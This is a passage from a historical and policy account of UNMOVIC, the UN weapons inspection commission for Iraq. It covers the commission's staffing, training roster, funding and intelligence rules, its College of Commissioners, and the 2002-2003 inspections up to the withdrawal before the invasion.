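By April 2000, before UNMOVIC had recruited anyone under the plan, about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, so the hiring rules were probably not the main reason for their departure. Inspections had stopped sixteen months earlier, and the Council had spent most of that time arguing about what should replace UNSCOM.

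Replacements were scarce because very few people have ever produced chemical or biological agents in bulk or put them into weapons, and they come from a handful of countries. Even missile engineers and fermenter specialists with the right background were hard to find. But the Council had told Blix to recruit from the broadest possible range of countries. UNMOVIC thought this had been worthwhile. Staff from countries without weapons programmes brought other skills and could temper their colleagues' judgements, and Iraq could not plausibly accuse a team of many nationalities of pursuing one government's agenda.

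Blix made less progress in recruiting women. UNMOVIC had ten women among its 43 professional staff at headquarters in November 2000, and ten among 73 two years later. This mattered in practice because inspectors sometimes had to search private homes and areas reserved for women.

### The roster and its training

UNMOVIC could not afford to keep a full inspectorate waiting in New York, so it trained outside experts, sent them back to their ordinary jobs and put their names on a roster. It would hire them when needed on short UN contracts, so that Article 100 applied to them too. The roster would add people and rare skills to a permanent staff who knew Iraq's programmes.

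UNMOVIC required candidates to take a course of about a month before joining its roster. According to its *Second quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000), the first course began in July 2000 with 44 people of 19 nationalities. They studied inspectors' legal rights, Iraq's weapons programmes, dual-use technology, inspection techniques and safety. Academics from Columbia University taught them about Iraq's history, politics and society, because Iraq had accused UNSCOM's inspectors of cultural insensitivity. In his *Introductory lecture* to the fifth course, in Geneva, Blix put inspection in a wider context because he thought the other lecturers were unlikely to do so (Blix, 2002).

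By November 2002 UNMOVIC had held six of these general courses for a total of 321 participants, some of them headquarters staff. It also ran advanced courses on subjects such as missiles and remote monitoring, and trained some of its headquarters staff as chief inspectors. Unlike many of UNSCOM's inspectors, the trainees had met and worked together before they reached Iraq.

UNMOVIC still relied heavily on governments for training. The United States provided facilities and safety instructors for the first course free of charge, and France did the same for the second, according to UNMOVIC's *Third quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000). Austria, Germany and Sweden helped with later courses, and China supported an advanced chemical course in Beijing. Many lecturers worked without a fee. This dependence was milder than UNSCOM's, since the help came from several countries and none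 of them sent the inspectors into the field.

The chairman's quarterly reports give these totals for the end of each month:

| Month | Professional staff at headquarters | Their nationalities | Experts on the roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 43 | 20 | 23 |
| November 2001 | 46 | 24 | 180 |
| May 2002 | 58 | 24 | 230 |
| August 2002 | 63 | 27 | 220 |
| November 2002 | 73 | 29 | 267 |

UNMOVIC's headquarters staff grew during 2002 only partly because it was preparing for inspections. That May, according to UNMOVIC's *Ninth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002), the Council also gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA the task of checking Iraq's import contracts under the oil-for-food programme against a long list of goods with possible military uses. About 2,000 contracts were already on hold and needed review. UNMOVIC created new posts for this work. It also filled positions it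 had left vacant until talks with Iraq made inspections seem possible.

UNMOVIC also had to maintain the roster, because its members had other jobs and might not be free when Blix called. It sent them a newsletter and invited them back for further training, which more than 80 had attended by May 2002. The roster shrank slightly that summer, when UNMOVIC ran no general course to add new members. The reports do not explain the drop, but some members had probably joined the headquarters staff or become unavailable.

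UNMOVIC later called the roster "a real asset", but it had created the roster itself and was judging it on a single deployment of less than four months. Even with the courses, UNMOVIC never had enough interpreters who understood both the technical vocabulary and Iraqi usage, and a second translator often read a document differently from the first.

The quality of the training is also hard to separate from the length of the wait. UNMOVIC had time to run six courses because Iraq kept it out. It used the same time to write standard procedures, an administrative manual and a handbook for inspectors, none of which UNSCOM had when it started. Findlay thought UNMOVIC had used the waiting period "to great advantage". A body that had to deploy within weeks could copy the curriculum, but it would need to train people beforehand.

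### Paying for inspections with Iraqi oil

UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's 0.8 per cent share of Iraq's oil revenue, which the oil-for-food programme collected in an account under UN control, so UNMOVIC did not have to ask governments for donations. Blix submitted a budget estimate each year through the Secretary-General, and UNMOVIC could then hire staff and buy equipment under ordinary UN procedures.

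As Ekeus pointed out, oil money had also funded UNSCOM, and neither body drew on the regular UN budget. But UNSCOM had built its staff and methods around loans and gifts before that money arrived, while UNMOVIC had a reliable income from the beginning and could design itself around it.

The arrangement still had two weak points. First, Iraq could cut off the income by refusing to sell oil on the UN's terms, as it had until 1996. By 2000 it was less likely to do so, because the same account paid for its food and medicine imports, so stopping sales would have hurt Iraq far more than UNMOVIC.

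The other was that the oil-for-food programme, UNMOVIC's source of funds, expired every six months unless the Council renewed it, even though UNMOVIC's mandate had no expiry date. The account also existed only because of sanctions. If the Council lifted them, Iraq would remain liable for UNMOVIC's costs, but the Council would have to find another way to collect the money.

Blix told the Council in February 2001 that it did not seem reasonable to sign helicopter contracts or hire many field staff while Iraq showed no sign of cooperating. Delaying these commitments saved money but left several large tasks until the last moment. UNMOVIC concluded an agreement for a field office in Cyprus, its main supply base for Iraq, only on 30 October 2002, four weeks before the first inspection.

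### Equipment, imagery and laboratories

UNSCOM had borrowed its equipment, but UNMOVIC bought or leased most of what it needed, so it could choose the instruments and train inspectors on them in advance. UNMOVIC's spokesman told RFE/RL (2001) that most of the monitoring equipment UNSCOM had used was now obsolete, and that new portable kits would let inspectors analyse samples on the spot.

Before inspections began, UNMOVIC bought only enough equipment for training, including air samplers, tamper-proof seals, gas masks and satellite phones. It asked suppliers how quickly they could deliver the rest, according to UNMOVIC's *Tenth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). By November 2002 it was shipping computers, cameras and sensors to Baghdad.

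Satellite images were UNMOVIC's clearest gain in independence from governments. UNSCOM had relied on governments almost entirely for these images and often for their interpretation. By 2001 private companies were selling images good enough for planning inspections, and UNMOVIC signed a contract with one company. UNMOVIC's *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) describes how its analysts compared the new images with about 15,000 older ones to find buildings that had changed since 1998. UNMOVIC also paid research institutes in California and France to search published sources for signs of weapons activity.

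UNMOVIC still relied on governments. Blix kept asking them for their own satellite images, which he called very valuable. When inspections resumed, governments also lent surveillance aircraft and some unusual instruments, such as ground-penetrating radar.

A member state supplied the encryption that protected some messages between Baghdad and New York. The Compendium does not name the state, or distinguish between UNSCOM and UNMOVIC here. The inspectors knew that some countries could probably decrypt the messages, but their priority was to keep Iraq from reading them, and a system of their own would have been expensive and perhaps no safer. They sent the most sensitive material by messenger. Accepting that risk was sensible for keeping inspections a surprise to Iraq, but it did not fully answer the complaint about eavesdropping by a Council member, which had ruined UNSCOM's reputation.

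For chemical and biological samples, UNMOVIC planned a small screening laboratory in Baghdad and a network of outside laboratories that it would inspect and accredit, in place of the single national laboratories that UNSCOM had sometimes relied on. The network took a long time to set up. By the end of August 2002, UNMOVIC's staff had visited 11 laboratories and received proposals from six, but had not finished evaluating the proposals. The network was working by 2003, when one of the laboratories identified the strain of anthrax bacteria in bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed, according to UNMOVIC (2003).

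### Separating inspection from analysis

At UNSCOM, the same few experts had handled both inspection and analysis. Blix gave these jobs to separate divisions. The inspection division, Planning and Operations, had units for biological weapons, chemical weapons, missiles and inspections that combined several fields. The analysis division, Analysis and Assessment, had four matching units. Inspectors would pass their findings to the analysts, who would compare them with satellite images, import records and Iraq's declarations, and suggest more sites to inspect and questions to ask.

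This gave UNMOVIC staff who had time to think and could offer a second opinion on what the inspectors had found. The analysts' largest task before 2002 was to list the unresolved disarmament issues. They went back to the original declarations and inspection reports, in an archive of more than a million documents, rather than simply adopting the lists that UNSCOM and the Amorim panel had left. They then grouped related issues into clusters to judge which ones mattered. UNMOVIC's *Sixth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) acknowledges that some issues had lost importance with time, but that key tasks remained.

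Blix also wanted specialists in different weapons to share their information. This made sense because Iraq's weapons programmes had overlapped. About thirty sites had contributed to the biological programme, and several of them had also been used for work on missiles or chemical weapons. UNSCOM's teams had tended to keep to their own subjects. Sometimes two teams arrived at the same site at once, or a team reached a supposedly new site and found that colleagues inspected it regularly. UNMOVIC had one division plan every inspection, which should have reduced this duplication, but it thought its time in Iraq had been too short to prove that it did.

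Because of the split, UNMOVIC needed two sets of experts in each field. Blix had intended staff to rotate between the divisions, so that inspectors would learn what the analysts needed and analysts would learn how reliable field data were, but this did not happen. During the inspections, UNMOVIC also had to prepare detailed reports for the Council, which required the same experienced people. UNMOVIC described the result as "a tug of war" between the divisions.

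UNMOVIC made the shortage worse with its rule that only headquarters staff could be chief inspectors. UNSCOM had often appointed them from outside. The rule kept inspections under people UNMOVIC knew and had trained, but each team in the field took an experienced person away from New York. The first team to enter Iraq, on 25 November 2002, consisted of 11 headquarters experts, according to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). Less than two weeks later Iraq was due to submit a full declaration of its weapons programmes, which headquarters would have to analyse.

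UNMOVIC thought the problem might have eased as roster members gained experience and could replace headquarters staff. That is plausible, but the inspections ended too soon to test it. The division of labour was probably sound, but UNMOVIC was short of people who could do either job, and it had deliberately kept its permanent staff small.

### A single entry point for intelligence

Blix's plan restored the Amorim panel's rule of one-way intelligence, which the Council had left out of Resolution 1284. Governments could give intelligence only to Blix or to the head of an office for outside information, who would judge whether it was useful and show it only to Blix and to people he named. According to the article in Global Policy Forum's archive, France had hoped Blix would set up a similar check, a team to test the credibility of foreign intelligence, so that no government could manipulate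 UNMOVIC.

Under the rule, UNMOVIC could still ask a government to clarify a report or indicate what kind of information it wanted. Any such request revealed a little about what the inspectors knew or suspected, so the flow of information could never be strictly one-way. But UNMOVIC could no longer share its findings in exchange for a tip, and it had no reason to let a government install equipment and keep part of what the equipment collected.

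UNMOVIC acknowledged that the one-way rule put it at a disadvantage, because agencies that supply intelligence expect to learn whether it was any good. The Compendium cites the saying that those who do not give do not get. The official in charge visited several capitals to ask for information, and some governments briefed UNMOVIC on changes at Iraqi sites. UNMOVIC admitted that it could not tell how much others had withheld, or whether the reason was the one-way rule or fear of leaks. Private companies, which had sold Iraq much of its equipment, also withheld information.

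Secrecy also limited discussion within UNMOVIC. Blix wanted his divisions to talk openly and held weekly meetings of senior staff, but much of the most useful information could go only to those who needed it. The plan let him decide who did. An analyst might therefore assess a site without knowing why UNMOVIC had chosen to inspect it. This restriction was a reasonable way to keep inspections secret from Iraq and give governments some confidence that UNMOVIC would protect their sources.

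### The College of Commissioners

On 10 March 2000 Annan appointed the 16 members of the College. Fifteen each came from a different country, including the Council's five permanent members, and the other was an official in the UN's disarmament department. Blix chaired the meetings, held at least every three months. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the treaty banning those weapons, sent observers. UNMOVIC's website lists 11 regular sessions and one special session by the end of November 2002.

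UNSCOM also had commissioners, who met only twice a year. Some took part in inspections, and the group met without the chairman and drafted its own report advising him. Blix presided over the new College, and a secretary from his office prepared the agenda and recorded the conclusions. The College's members met more often than UNSCOM's commissioners had, but were less involved in running the work.

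In August 2000 they discussed how UNSCOM had handled sites that Iraq considered sensitive, and what rules UNMOVIC should follow there. In November they supported principles for taking and analysing samples. They also discussed how to interpret the time limits in Resolution 1284, but reached no conclusion.

They then took up the questions that the Council had avoided. In February 2001 Blix showed them examples from the draft list of unresolved disarmament issues. They asked the staff to develop it further, taking account of members' different views, and to explain how much each issue mattered and how Iraq might resolve it. That August they debated a staff paper on the meaning of "key remaining disarmament tasks" and of the "cooperation" required of Iraq. Russia, France and the United States had disagreed about these terms since the resolution was adopted. The staff "took note of the various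 opinions expressed".

Members of the College officially served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, but UNMOVIC acknowledged that some voiced national views and concerns. The appointments suggest that everyone expected this, and that the permanent members of the Security Council had informally reserved seats. When the American, Chinese and British members resigned in 2001 and 2002, Annan replaced each with someone from the same country, whereas a Mexican joined the College when the Finnish member resigned.

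UNMOVIC thought this was useful. The College gave Council members, especially the permanent five, a way to comment informally on the inspectors' work before a disagreement reached the Council. Blix could learn what Russia or the United States was likely to object to while he still had time to change a draft. The risk was that he would soften his reports to avoid trouble. The public record of the College's meetings doesn't show whether he ever did, because it mentions differences of opinion without attributing them to anyone.

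### Whether the College controlled UNMOVIC

Resolution 1284 gave the College of Commissioners an advisory role, with no vote on the chairman's decisions and no power to block a report. The Iraq Inquiry described the College as controlling UNMOVIC, but the founding documents do not support that description.

The organisational plan is more explicit, making the Executive Chairman responsible to the Council for everything UNMOVIC did and giving him "authority and overall control" of its operations and administration. He appointed the staff and could take urgent matters straight to the Council. The plan mentions the College only as a source of advice. *Secretary General Names Iraqi Weapons Commission Advisors* (Aita, 2000), a US government news report from the week of the appointments, likewise described the College's members as a board to advise UNMOVIC.

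Practice was consistent with the texts. The quarterly reports routinely record that Blix consulted the College on their contents, and none of those from 2000 to 2002 mentions its approval. At talks in July 2002, Iraq asked UNMOVIC to join it in assessing the unresolved disarmament issues before inspections resumed. UNMOVIC refused because Resolution 1284 required it to work in Iraq first. The College endorsed Blix's handling of the talks nearly two months later, at the end of August.

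The obligation to consult carried some weight. Blix had to hear from nationals of all five permanent members before sending a written report to the Council, and ignoring a strong objection from one of them would have been unwise. But he was free to ignore it, and the Council, if anyone, controlled UNMOVIC.

The reports from these years show little sign of the micromanagement and paralysis that van Walsum had feared. The College asked for more work on some papers and left some questions open, but UNMOVIC recruited its staff, trained its inspectors and was ready when Iraq agreed to admit them. This was an easy test, because UNMOVIC had not yet found anything in Iraq for the Council to argue about. On 26 November 2002, the day before the first inspection, the College told Blix that the Council's continued and united support would be vital.

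## The inspections of November 2002 to March 2003

The College had some reason to expect the Council's support. On 8 November 2002 all fifteen members had voted for *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, which gave UNMOVIC stronger powers than UNSCOM ever had. But by March 2003 the members were openly divided over whether to give the inspectors more time, and the United States and Britain went to war while UNMOVIC was still expanding its work.

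### Resolution 1441

The Council, acting under Chapter VII, decided that Iraq was in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations. In law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to release the other side from its own commitments. The Council gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply. It also recalled that the 1991 ceasefire had depended on Iraq accepting those obligations, so a government could argue that another breach would end the ceasefire.

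Iraq had to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, including any work it described as civilian. The Council set four deadlines:

| Step | Time limit | Date it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq confirms that it will comply | 7 days from notification | 13 November 2002 |
| Iraq submits its declaration | 30 days from adoption | 7 December 2002 |
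| Inspections resume | 45 days from adoption | 27 November 2002 |
| Inspectors update the Council | 60 days after inspections resume | 27 January 2003 |

Iraq and the inspectors kept to this timetable, but the Council had not said how long the inspections should last.

Many of the new powers addressed ways Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM. Inspectors could now enter the eight presidential sites on the same terms as any other site, which ended the special procedures Annan had negotiated in 1998. They could declare a zone around a site where Iraq had to stop all ground and air movement, so nobody could remove anything during a search. They could fly and land aircraft freely, take documents out of the country without an Iraqi search, and demand the names of everyone who had worked on the weapons programmes. They could also interview anyone in private, in Iraq or abroad, and help interviewees and their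 families leave the country.

In October, Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, had sent Iraq a letter on practical arrangements, and the Council also made its terms binding. Iraq would learn of an inspection at an undeclared site only when the inspectors arrived. UNMOVIC would give Iraq a portion of its samples where feasible, which UNSCOM had not done.

Paragraph 4 of the resolution mattered most for what came later. It defined false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration "and" a failure to cooperate as a further material breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (Squassoni, 2003) explained that some people thought omissions alone would be enough, while others thought Iraq would also have to withhold cooperation.

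Council members also disagreed about what should follow a breach, and as in 1999 they agreed on a text without settling their main dispute. The press release *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (United Nations, 2002) summarises their statements. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, said that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", meaning that it did not authorise force by itself. But he added that if the Council failed to act, the text would not stop any country from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. Greenstock, for Britain, said that the Council would discuss any further breach and that he expected it to meet its responsibilities. China and Russia stressed that only the inspectors could report violations. Mexico said that any use of force needed the Council's explicit prior approval. Syria voted in favour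 only after permanent members had assured it that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext to attack Iraq.

### From the baseline to the search for leads

Blix and ElBaradei visited Baghdad on 18 and 19 November, according to the IAEA (2003). The first inspections followed on 27 November, nearly four weeks before the Council's deadline. Findlay, in Arms Control Today, described the early visits as low-key and designed partly to test whether Iraq would cooperate. When Iraq offered almost no resistance, UNMOVIC moved to an average of eight inspections a day. Teams typically had eight inspectors but ranged from two to 40.

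Until the beginning of 2003, the inspectors concentrated on re-establishing a baseline, because no UN inspector had seen most of these factories and laboratories for four years. The *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) describes what they did at each site that UNSCOM had inspected. The inspectors recorded the function and contents of every building, checked the equipment UNSCOM had tagged, attached new tags and seals, took samples, talked to the staff and looked for places to install monitoring cameras. They could then compare their findings with Iraq's declaration.

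In mid-January 2003 the inspectors began following leads from earlier inspections, Iraqi documents and foreign intelligence, and returned to the most important sites. On 16 January UNMOVIC's chemical experts found 12 empty warheads for chemical rockets in a bunker at a storage depot. The same day inspectors found about 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, many of them about using lasers to enrich uranium.

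Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Council on 27 January that UNMOVIC had built up its presence in Iraq from nothing to 260 people in two months. About 100 of them were inspectors. UNMOVIC's successive reports and Findlay's final figures show how the work grew:

| Running total in early 2003 | Inspections | Sites | Sites not inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | About 300 | More than 230 | More than 20 |
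| 14 February | More than 400 | More than 300 | Not given |
| 28 February | More than 550 | About 350 | 44 |
| 17 March | 731 | 411 | 88 |

UNMOVIC averaged about five inspections a day in the first two months and nine or ten in the last few weeks, when it also visited as many new sites as in the previous three months. It could therefore do more by March than the total of 731 inspections suggests, but it had spent less of the period looking in new places than that total implies.

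Missile teams carried out 219 of the inspections (30 per cent), biological teams 205 (28 per cent), chemical teams 161 (22 per cent) and multidisciplinary teams 146 (20 per cent). The IAEA separately conducted 237 inspections at 148 sites.

Most of the sites were around Baghdad or the northern city of Mosul. UNMOVIC opened a field office in a Mosul hotel in early January and had 28 staff there by late February. From Mosul it could reach northern sites quickly without sending a team from Baghdad. UNMOVIC planned a similar office for Basra, in the south, but did not open it before the war. It inspected only seven sites in the southern third of Iraq. According to Findlay, the Basra office would have allowed more thorough inspections there and made them harder to anticipate.

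### Aircraft, samples and access

UNMOVIC began using helicopters at the end of December and eventually had eight, which it hired from Canadian, Russian and British companies. They carried inspectors and hovered near large sites to watch for vehicles leaving during a search. Iraq at first insisted on sending its own helicopters with them into the no-fly zones, where American and British aircraft might have attacked them. UNMOVIC solved this by carrying the Iraqi escorts in its own helicopters, as UNSCOM had done.

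Surveillance planes took longer because Iraq would not guarantee the safety of the American U-2 without conditions that went beyond Resolution 1441 and past practice. Iraq relented on 10 February, and the U-2 made its first flight a week later. A French Mirage followed on 26 February. Both planes could deliver digital images to New York within hours, but they had flown only 16 missions when the inspections ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Germany had promised drones and Russia had offered a plane that could photograph at night, but neither was in use before the withdrawal.

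By mid-February the inspectors had collected more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples and screened three quarters of them in their Baghdad laboratory. The results were consistent with Iraq's declarations. They were useful evidence about the sampled sites, but could not rule out stocks hidden elsewhere.

Iraq gave UNMOVIC far better access than it had given UNSCOM. The inspectors entered presidential sites, military bases, universities and private homes, and worked on Fridays, Christmas Day and New Year's Day. They gave no notice, and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq had known in advance where they were going. By late January Iraq had delayed them at only one site.

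There was still some friction. Iraq sent as many as five escorts for each inspector until it agreed in January to reduce the number to about one. Crowds demonstrated outside UNMOVIC's offices, and Iraqi officials publicly accused inspectors of asking questions on behalf of intelligence agencies. When five inspectors went sightseeing at a mosque, Iraq complained about an unannounced inspection and about questions that, as Blix acknowledged to the Council, had nothing to do with weapons.

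Blix had told his inspectors to be "effective and correct" and not to humiliate or provoke the Iraqis. He suggested in an interview with Pomper and Kerr, published in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, that injured pride might explain some of Iraq's refusals to admit UNSCOM. But he also told the Council that strong outside pressure might well account for the better access. The timing supports this, since Iraq had accepted inspectors only when threatened with invasion. The redesign had not been enough to get inspectors into Iraq, but it may have left Iraq with fewer excuses for refusing them access once they were there.

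### Cooperation on process and on substance

Blix organised his reports to the Council around two kinds of cooperation. Cooperation on process meant letting inspectors in, providing escorts and services, and allowing flights. Cooperation on substance meant declaring all banned weapons and either handing them over or producing evidence that they no longer existed.

On 27 January Blix told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today". Iraq had apparently decided in principle to cooperate on process, he said, but needed to make a similar decision on substance: "It is not enough to open doors." Iraq's declaration ran to some 12,000 pages, but most of them reprinted earlier documents. Iraq had resubmitted one old document without a table showing an import of material for growing bacteria. Blix thought the omission was deliberate because the pages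 had been renumbered. Iraq had named about 400 people from its past weapons programmes, although UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500.

Squassoni wrote that the media generally took this briefing as evidence that Iraq was not complying, and the White House said the same. But Blix had said that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none.

His next briefing was more favourable to Iraq. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003), he reported that UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. Many items were still unaccounted for, but he warned the Council not to conclude that they existed. The papers Iraq had provided on some of the open questions contained no new evidence, but Blix thought they might indicate a more active attitude. Iraq had also listed 83 people who it said had taken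 part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991, and had set up two commissions to search for banned items and for documents.

UNMOVIC was harsher in its written report at the end of February. It called the disarmament results "very limited so far" and found it hard to understand why Iraq had not taken some of these steps earlier. By 7 March, when Blix updated the Council in person, Iraq had begun destroying missiles that UNMOVIC had ruled illegal and had sent more information. Resolution 1441 required Iraq's cooperation to be both active and immediate. According to Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain*, Blix said that Iraq's recent initiatives could be called active, "or even 'proactive'", but that after three or four months they were not "immediate" cooperation.

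Blix's distinction was accurate, but both sides in the Council could use it. Governments that wanted inspections to continue could point to the access and the growing activity, and those that wanted to end them could point to the missing evidence. Iraq could also fail the test of cooperation on substance either because it was hiding weapons or because it had destroyed them without keeping proof. Blix acknowledged in February that providing evidence might not always be easy for Iraq, but he insisted that finding it was not the inspectors' job.

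### The dispute over private interviews

Where documents were missing, inspectors could interview people who had worked in the weapons programmes. An engineer who had helped to pour anthrax into the ground in 1991 could say how much there had been, and inspectors could compare that account with those of colleagues. But witnesses had good reason to fear saying anything the government disliked, and UNSCOM had seen Iraqi officials interrupt and intimidate them. So the Council had given UNMOVIC the right to interview people in private.

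By 27 January UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad. All of them insisted on meeting at an Iraqi government office or having an official present. Blix suggested that they might want proof that they had not said anything forbidden. Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept, and three did so shortly before Blix's visit to Baghdad in February. Others wanted to tape their interviews, which would have shown the authorities exactly what they had said. In all, UNMOVIC requested 54 private interviews and held 14, most of them in March.

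American officials wanted UNMOVIC to take scientists and their families out of Iraq so that the scientists could speak freely. Iraq agreed in December to let them leave if they wished. But UNMOVIC had not arranged any interviews abroad by 7 March, when Blix said that he would soon request some. According to Squassoni, Blix had suggested that it was not the UN's job to entice defectors or abduct people.

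Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, thought the offer had to include asylum. He argued that UNSCOM could quickly have accounted for the weapons programmes if it had had 100 US residence permits to hand out. UNMOVIC had none. Senator Joseph Biden introduced a bill in January to provide up to 500 visas for Iraqi weapons workers and their families, but the Senate did not pass it until 20 March, after the war had begun.

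Findlay thought that if UNMOVIC failed to carry out any part of its mandate, it was because Blix was reluctant to interview scientists abroad. But he called this reluctance understandable, and thought such interviews would probably have achieved little because the scientists would still have feared the regime. That may be too pessimistic about people who could have brought their families out and stayed away for good. The criticism of UNMOVIC is fair in that it had held the right to conduct these interviews since November and was still working out how to use it in late February. But it needed a government to take the scientists in, and it could not compel anyone to go.

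The delay mattered because Iraq had only recently named people who it said had taken part in destroying the weapons in 1991. In June, Blix said in his *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) that there had been time to interview only a handful of them. He told Pomper and Kerr that interviews would have been the most promising line of work had the inspections continued.

### What intelligence agencies supplied

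Resolution 1441 asked all governments to give the inspectors information and to recommend sites to inspect. UNMOVIC and the IAEA complained early on that the United States had given them nothing they could act on. On 9 January Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, said his government had begun sharing significant intelligence a few days before but was still withholding sensitive information. In February George Tenet, the CIA director, told a Senate committee that the United States had now told the inspectors about every site of "high or moderate value" it knew of.

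By then Blix was more concerned about quality. On 7 March he said he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. UNMOVIC went to many places that intelligence agencies had suggested, but he told Pomper and Kerr that it had found anything in only three cases, none related to weapons of mass destruction. One of the three was presumably the scientist's papers on uranium enrichment, so he seems to have meant that none led to actual weapons. Critics had predicted that UNMOVIC's one-way rule would discourage governments from sharing intelligence. If Tenet's statement was accurate, the rule had not deprived the inspectors of much information.

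The disagreement became public after 5 February, when Powell presented the American evidence to the Council. He played recordings of Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs and cited human sources as evidence of about 18 mobile biological weapons laboratories. Nine days later Blix questioned one of Powell's examples, in which American analysts had identified trucks at a munitions depot as decontamination vehicles and concluded that Iraq was removing chemical weapons before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the two satellite images of the depot were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. The depot was also a declared site, where Iraq would have expected inspectors.

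Blix said that governments had many sources that inspectors lacked, but that inspectors could report only evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly. When inspectors found nothing at a suggested site, either Iraq had moved the weapons or the information was wrong, and one empty site was not enough to tell which. Repeated failures were a reason to doubt the sources as well as Iraq, but Washington seems to have treated them mainly as a sign of how well Iraq could hide things.

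UNMOVIC inspected several sites in connection with reports of mobile laboratories and found food-testing vehicles, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. It also discussed random road checks supported by helicopters, but had not started them when it left Iraq.

### How much longer?

UNMOVIC was working under two resolutions with different timetables. Resolution 1284 required a work programme listing the key remaining disarmament tasks within sixty days of the start of work in Iraq, which would have been late January if counted from the first inspection. Blix instead worked towards 27 March, as he explained in a statement published with his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003). He thought UNMOVIC had needed the months of inspections to choose the tasks well.

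Iraq would have had to cooperate for 120 days after monitoring became fully operational. UNMOVIC's monitoring cameras were still in Cyprus at the end of February. Even if everything had been ready on 27 March, the Council could not have considered suspending sanctions under this procedure before late July.

Resolution 1441 demanded immediate cooperation, and the last date it fixed was 27 January, when the inspectors updated the Security Council. After that, each government could decide when Iraq's final opportunity to comply had ended. Meanwhile, the United States was assembling an invasion force near Iraq. The threat of invasion had helped to get the inspectors into the country, but the United States was unlikely to keep that force waiting until July while UNMOVIC carried out the steps in Resolution 1284.

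The American and British case for stopping inspections began with Iraq's declaration. The Council had given Iraq one last chance to tell the truth, and Iraq had answered with old documents. Greenstock called Blix's January briefing a "catalogue of unresolved questions" and said only "100 per cent cooperation" could bring a peaceful solution, according to UN News' *After briefing by inspectors, Security Council plans to consult on Iraq Wednesday* (2003). On this view, more inspections could not make up for Iraq's failure to volunteer information. The White House contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons and shown inspectors everything. Tenet said there was "little chance" of finding hidden weapons without Iraqi data and full access.

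Supporters of war also argued that Iraq had made its recent concessions because of the imminent threat of force, not because it had decided to disarm. Bush said in February that Iraq was stalling for time. If that was right, Iraq might stop cooperating as soon as the troops left, as it had after earlier crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made many people in Washington less willing to risk waiting.

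Blix told the Council on 7 March that even with full Iraqi cooperation, verifying disarmament would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", because inspectors would still need to examine sites, analyse documents and interview witnesses. ElBaradei had said in January that the IAEA's nuclear inspection work should "run its natural course", and that the agency could provide credible assurances within a few months. RFE/RL reported that Russia and China also wanted to give the inspectors more time.

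The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, drew a different lesson from South Africa, where inspectors had needed more than two years to satisfy themselves even with the country's full cooperation. By that standard, it considered three months in Iraq very little. France proposed strengthening the inspections. Blix later argued that inspectors would also deter Iraq from restarting its programmes for as long as they stayed, whether or not they resolved every question about the past.

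The practical case for more time was stronger. UNMOVIC was inspecting faster than ever, had only just received surveillance planes and the names of witnesses, and had found no weapons that made it urgent to stop. But a few more months might not have settled the argument. Blix told Pomper and Kerr that many items might still have been unaccounted for, and that the United States might then have declared the effort over while other governments praised Iraq's cooperation. The realistic alternative to war was continued containment, with inspectors in Iraq and outside pressure to keep them there. The United States wanted something more decisive. Blix was willing to accept containment, although he recognised that the Council might tire of it.

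It is also doubtful that any result would have satisfied the US government. In March 2002 Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had said that tough inspections would be "a helpful step forward", but that regime change would be best for Iraq and the region. In April 2003 Blix said that American patience had seemed to run out at about the time Iraq became more active. He did not think one had caused the other. If anything, he thought Iraq had hurried because it saw that time was running out.

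### The withdrawal

Sources give different dates for the withdrawal because the UN ordered its international staff to leave on Monday 17 March, after receiving notice of imminent military action, and UNMOVIC left the next day. UNMOVIC was still carrying out inspections on 17 March, and Blix made his draft work programme available to the Council that day, ten days before it was due. The IAEA gives 17 March as the date it withdrew its own inspectors and staff.

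On 18 March UNMOVIC suspended its inspections, sealed its Baghdad offices and flew its international staff to Larnaca in Cyprus with some of its sensitive equipment. The Iraqi authorities cooperated fully with the evacuation.

On 19 March, the day the invasion began, Blix formally presented the work programme to the Council. It set out twelve key disarmament tasks for Iraq and plans for a large inspection staff that was no longer in the country. Blix said the programme seemed to have "only limited practical relevance in the current situation".

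## What the inspectors concluded, and how it compared with what was found after the invasion

The twelve tasks that Blix presented on the day of the invasion came from three years of analysis. UNMOVIC had identified about a hundred gaps in Iraq's accounts of its weapons and worked out which ones mattered most, but its inspectors closed very few of them. In May 2003 UNMOVIC reported that it had found no evidence of an active weapons programme, but did not say that Iraq had disarmed. The Iraq Survey Group, a much larger US-led team, then searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles either.

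### From a hundred gaps to twelve tasks

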